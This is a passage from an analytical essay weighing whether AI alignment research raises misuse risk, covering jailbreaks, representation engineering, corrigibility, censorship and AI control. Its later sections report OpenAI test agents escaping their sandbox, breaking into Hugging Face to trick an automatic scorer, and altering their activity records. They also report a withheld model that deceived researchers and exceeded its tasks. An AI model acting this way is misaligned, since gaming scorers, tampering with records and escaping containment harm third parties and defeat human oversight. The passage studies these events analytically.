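The normal rate of research also depends partly on alignment. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s, and it later made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience. ChatGPT's success then helped set off a race to build more powerful AI. Language agents could have a similar effect, since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected them to spread partly because they are more capable and easier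 to use than their rivals.

This doesn't refute Kirk-Giannini's test, which counts everything that follows from adopting a strategy, including faster progress. But people can easily misapply the test by assuming that research moves at the same speed whether or not the strategy is adopted. Nielsen grants that alignment work reduces certain risks, but he thinks the basic problem is the destructive power of advanced AI, whoever controls it. So he concludes that many people working on alignment have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. He doesn't estimate the size of either effect, so his conclusion is no better supported than Yum's.

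The best argument for Yum may come from Friederich's point that the danger of misuse outlasts the danger of misalignment. In the example where m falls from 10 to 1 percent, suppose that this gain happens only once and that easier alignment adds a misuse risk of 0.1 percent a year. The added risk then cancels the gain after about 95 years. Kirk-Giannini's test accounts for this only if u covers the whole period during which people can misuse AGI. The calculation also assumes that institutions never get better at preventing misuse, which seems too pessimistic.

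Kirk-Giannini doesn't answer Yum's fallback argument that uncertainty about the net effect is enough reason to worry unless there are compelling grounds for optimism. A natural answer would be that a large cut in the risk of losing control of AGI is such a ground. That should satisfy people who trust the 2023 estimates, but others would still have Yum's reason to worry.

Finally, Kirk-Giannini discusses malicious actors but not the concentration of power as such, which was Friederich's concern. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung share that concern, and doubt that any human could be trusted with the power that control of an AGI would give. Kirk-Giannini's later work makes the omission more noticeable. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, including work on surveillance and on the private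 concentration of power and resources. They object to treating the field as mainly about catastrophes.

By that standard, comparing only bioweapons and rogue AI is too narrow. Some of the lesser harms in Yum's table should also count, but only to the extent that alignment makes them more likely or worse. Alignment could add a lot to the risk of surveillance and the concentration of power, because a small group can do much more with AI systems that reliably obey it.

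## 2025 and 2026: how the tradeoff looks in real techniques and events

Applying Kirk-Giannini's test requires knowing how much alignment lowers the risk of losing control of AI and how much it raises the risk of misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung estimate neither, but unlike Yum, they examine whether some of the main alignment techniques would help people with bad intentions. They build on Yum and Friederich and end up fairly close to Kirk-Giannini's position, although their preprint doesn't cite his reply.

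### Aligned with whom?

Friederich argued, more or less from the definition of alignment, that an aligned AGI does whatever its operators want, so they can use it against everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the alignment target, the person or group whose goals the system is supposed to share. If the target is the five directors of a company, they could use the system against the rest of humanity and its goals wouldn't stop them. But if the target includes every being whose interests matter morally, the system would disregard none of them.

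That answers the argument from the definition, but it isn't very reassuring, because people's goals conflict. A system that serves everyone needs some way of weighing those goals, and whoever sets the weights has a good deal of power. Großmann (*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, 2026) doubts that human values define a single stable target, and argues that even aligned systems can do harm once many of them interact with each other and with human institutions.

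Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to seize power, but not well enough to carry out a would-be dictator's plans. That would be the best kind of partial alignment, though nobody has shown how to aim for it.

The distinction between static and dynamic alignment also matters a lot for language agents. A system is statically aligned with its target if their goals match now, whether or not the target's goals change later. It is dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching as the target's goals change, perhaps because its only goal is to do whatever the target currently wants. Suppose a government sets up an AI system to run fair elections, and a few years later wants to rig one. A system that is only statically aligned would keep running fair elections, while a dynamically aligned one would help rig the election.

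Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect more misuse from dynamic alignment, because anyone carrying out a long plan to abuse an AGI needs it to go along with each new step. If the government's original instructions contained a mistake, a statically aligned system would stick to it and so become misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind of alignment current training produces. Language agents seem mostly dynamic, since their owners can rewrite their goals at any time. In the Smallville simulation, for example, a user got the agent John Lin to run for office with a single remark.

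They also suggest research on AI that follows habits without planning, and on goals limited in time and space, such as having fun tonight rather than maximizing pleasure. But they expect any AGI to be able to plan, so AI that can't plan seems unlikely to be widely adopted.

### What the techniques do in practice

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think current alignment techniques probably increase misuse, although alignment doesn't do so by definition. They look mainly at two kinds of technique.

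One technique is learning from feedback. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made ChatGPT polite, and Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a language model gives the feedback, guided by written principles. Developers usually want the resulting model to be helpful, honest and harmless. But a helpful and honest model is useful to a poisoner as well as to a pharmacist, and only the harmlessness training counteracts this. That training is also the easiest part to defeat. Users can get around it with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and a tiny amount of further training can overwrite it. A model never trained to be helpful or honest would arguably be much less dangerous to begin with, even without any training to refuse requests.

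Großmann cites a related game-theory result by Mattsson and colleagues (2026) showing that if an AI system can't tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign ones also helps the malicious ones.

The other technique is representation engineering, which edits a model's internal activity directly. Researchers first train a separate program to recognize when the network's activity represents a concept such as honesty. They can then insert that pattern of activity to make the model more honest, or insert the opposite pattern to make it less honest. The same method can make a model more or less inclined to seek power, so it is a very clear case of dual use.

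How much a technique helps malicious people depends on who can use it. Anyone who can send a model text can try a jailbreak. Training on feedback requires at least an interface that lets the company's customers adjust the model. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, so for now only its designers can do it, unless someone steals the model or the company publishes its weights (the numbers that determine how the network behaves). Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with the skill can use all three techniques.

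The evidence available in 2025 on misuse by users was mixed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention two studies that asked people to plan a biological attack. Participants with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly more workable plans than those with only the internet. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect this to change as models learn more virology, and they cite early signs that it was already changing.

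Misuse by designers is simpler, because designers can retrain a model however they like. GPT-4 refuses harmful requests even from the people who made it, but they could remove the refusals, and a dictator could force them to. For the same reason, an alignment target that includes everyone protects people only until someone with access to the model changes the target.

In their 2022 paper on constitutional AI, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that their method lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend, and so makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". These developers were trying to make AI safer, yet their statement is very close to the first two premises of Yum's argument.

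A sufficiently capable AGI might resist misuse by itself, since one with the firm goal of not helping tyrants would probably be good at not helping them. But few customers want an assistant that resists their requests, and many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or give it new goals. A corrigible AGI is easier to stop when it goes wrong, but also easier for a thief or a dictator to redirect. The tradeoff seems hardest to avoid here because corrigibility produces both effects.

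The rest of the argument is plausible, but Kirk-Giannini's test shows a weakness in it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reason that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because nobody could predict or direct what the system did. That compares current techniques with no alignment at all, a baseline as artificial as Kirk-Giannini's. Someone deciding whether to fund another year of alignment research needs to know how much that year would add to the risk of misuse, which could be much less than the first years added.

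### Measures that might avoid the tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they inevitably increase misuse, depending on how much they increase it and how much they reduce the risk from misalignment. This is essentially Kirk-Giannini's position. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also look for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other.

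Their main technical candidate is robustness, keeping a system's behavior stable when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Robustness research could defeat jailbreaks, and it doesn't directly enable misuse because it doesn't give a system new goals. They add in a footnote that people can't redirect a perfectly robust system whose goals were bad from the start. They also see promise in AI control, a set of methods for limiting the damage from a system even if it tries to subvert its overseers.

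They put more weight on governance. Less racing between companies and countries would leave more time to deal with both dangers. Independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and rules that make sellers of computing power check who their customers are might do the same. Such measures should help more against misuse than against a sudden takeover, because misuse depends on who has access to AGI, what equipment they have and who is watching them, whereas a takeover by a sufficiently powerful system would leave institutions little chance to respond.

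Some policies still face the tradeoff. Funding alignment research also contributes to any misuse that the resulting techniques make possible. Publishing a model's weights lets more people misuse it and makes it harder to keep the model aligned, but it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies.

### Alignment as a tool for censors

In August 2026, Ball and Hackemann argued in *Position* that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". The methods that keep a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also keep it from discussing a massacre. Ball and Hackemann are concerned with governments and AI companies, so their argument is closer to Friederich's worry about concentrated power than to Yum's worry about criminals.

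To avoid calling every refusal censorship, they count something as misuse only if it violates internationally recognized human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. They then go through the stages at which developers shape a model:

| Stage | How hard it is to change | How deep the change goes | Reported use for control |
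|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Very expensive and needs experts | The model never learns what the filter removes | Chinese companies remove text that matches lists of forbidden keywords |
| Training the finished model | Moderate | Lasting, though further training can undo it | China's internet regulator has companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse |
| Hidden instructions and filters during use | Easy and often nearly free | Shallow | A Chinese chatbot replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

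About half of the prompts that Chinese models must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Western models also tend to give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script has passed through government censorship.

The American example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company. Ball and Hackemann report that the chatbot's tone changed soon after Musk promised to fix answers he disagreed with, apparently because the company changed its hidden instructions. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led it to praise Hitler, which presumably went further than anyone had asked. People who try to make a model share their views can end up with a misaligned one.

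These cases are better evidence than anything Yum had, because they involve real alignment methods in use. But they don't show how much the methods added to the harm. As Ball and Hackemann note, a government can ban foreign models, which China has done, and keyword filters don't really come from alignment research. The harm also differs from the misuse catastrophes in Kirk-Giannini's comparison. It belongs in a sum of all expected harms, where hundreds of millions of people slowly losing access to the truth could weigh heavily.

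The paper also points to a possible harm from robustness. Ball and Hackemann discuss, but don't adopt, the view that jailbreaks protect freedom much as virtual private networks do, by letting people get around a censor. If a government controls the model, research that defeats jailbreaks helps the government. Robustness therefore avoids the tradeoff only when the danger comes from the model's users rather than its designers.

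Ball and Hackemann nevertheless reject a halt to alignment research. They point to suicides linked to chatbots with poor or missing safeguards, and to the help a model without safeguards could give criminals and terrorists. They also think alignment will become critical as AI acts with less supervision. Instead of a halt, they want independent audits of how companies align their models, public tests for censorship and political bias, and enough competing models that users can switch. Audits and competition would do little for someone in a country whose government approves every model. Ball and Hackemann partly admit this, so they want tests that work without a company's cooperation.

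### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during a test of their hacking skills, the agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into computers at both companies. No one at OpenAI wanted the attack, and some of the agents noted in their reasoning that it was probably outside the scope of their task. OpenAI called it a warning shot, and evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

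The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated separately and found that about 700 agents took part, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. This is the same as the Lego problem, except that these agents could do damage outside the laboratory.

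This incident bears on *m*, the chance of a misalignment catastrophe. Yum's remark that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly is much harder to accept after hundreds of agents cooperated for days on something nobody had asked for. But the incident wasn't a catastrophe, and the agents were pursuing a test score, not control over people. They also ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public models have, and some were allowed far more reasoning. The incident makes a competent loss of control more believable, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophic one is. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

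The incident is also a partial test of the idea that people can keep agents safe by reading their plans. The agents wrote their reasoning in English, and investigators later used it to work out what had happened and why. But OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later. Some agents also worked on altering the records of what they had done. So readable reasoning helps only if something checks it in time and the agents can't tamper with it. OpenAI has since put much more computing power into automatic monitoring.

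### A model that OpenAI held back

Two months later, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

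If poor alignment keeps a powerful model off the market, better alignment would presumably have put it on the market sooner. This is an inference from one case, and nobody has measured the effect. But like Nielsen's example of ChatGPT, it suggests that the pace of AI depends partly on alignment, which makes Kirk-Giannini's simple baseline harder to use. In August, OpenAI had already paused some work on its models over safety, while Anthropic insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If Anthropic was right, this is another example of safety work letting a company go faster.

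The case also suggests that alignment prevents somewhat less harm than a comparison with no alignment implies. Companies that can't align a model may notice and hold it back, which lowers *m* even without alignment. In the first example in the earlier table, *u*, the chance of a misuse catastrophe, could rise from 5 to about 13.6 percent before alignment did more harm than good. If cautious companies would have brought *m* down from 10 to 6 percent anyway, that limit falls to about 9.8 percent. Holding models back lowers *m* only when tests catch the problem and the company is willing to give up the sales.

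### More attacks with AI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combine hacking programs, originally built to test an organization's defenses, with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. As late as September 22, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes.

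This evidence about misuse fits Yum's prediction that criminals would take up AI agents quickly, but it is of little use for estimating *u*, which covers only catastrophes. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly everything it saw. The tools are also easy to detect, at least for now. So the rise shows that AI is making familiar crimes faster and cheaper, which could still add up to a lot of harm.

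None of the evidence measures how much of that harm comes from alignment. Attackers now have more capable models, lower prices, ready-made hacking programs and AI that does what they tell it to. Only the last has much to do with alignment, and companies would have worked on it anyway because their customers pay for obedient AI.

One attack from the summer suggests how better alignment might add to the risk from AI. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) quotes a security researcher who thinks that someone with no experience of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, could have carried it out with AI. But the AI agent may have made up the bitcoin address, in which case the attacker would never have received a payment, and it encrypted the files in a way that made them impossible to recover. An agent that did what its user intended would have carried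 out the extortion more effectively, although these flaws may have been a failure of competence and not of alignment.

Researchers would need to compare what malicious users can do with two equally capable models, one better aligned than the other, to measure the contribution of alignment. The two studies of biological attacks instead compared a language model with the internet alone. Even a careful experiment would have trouble separating the effects, because developers use the same training methods to make a model follow instructions and to make it refuse harmful ones.
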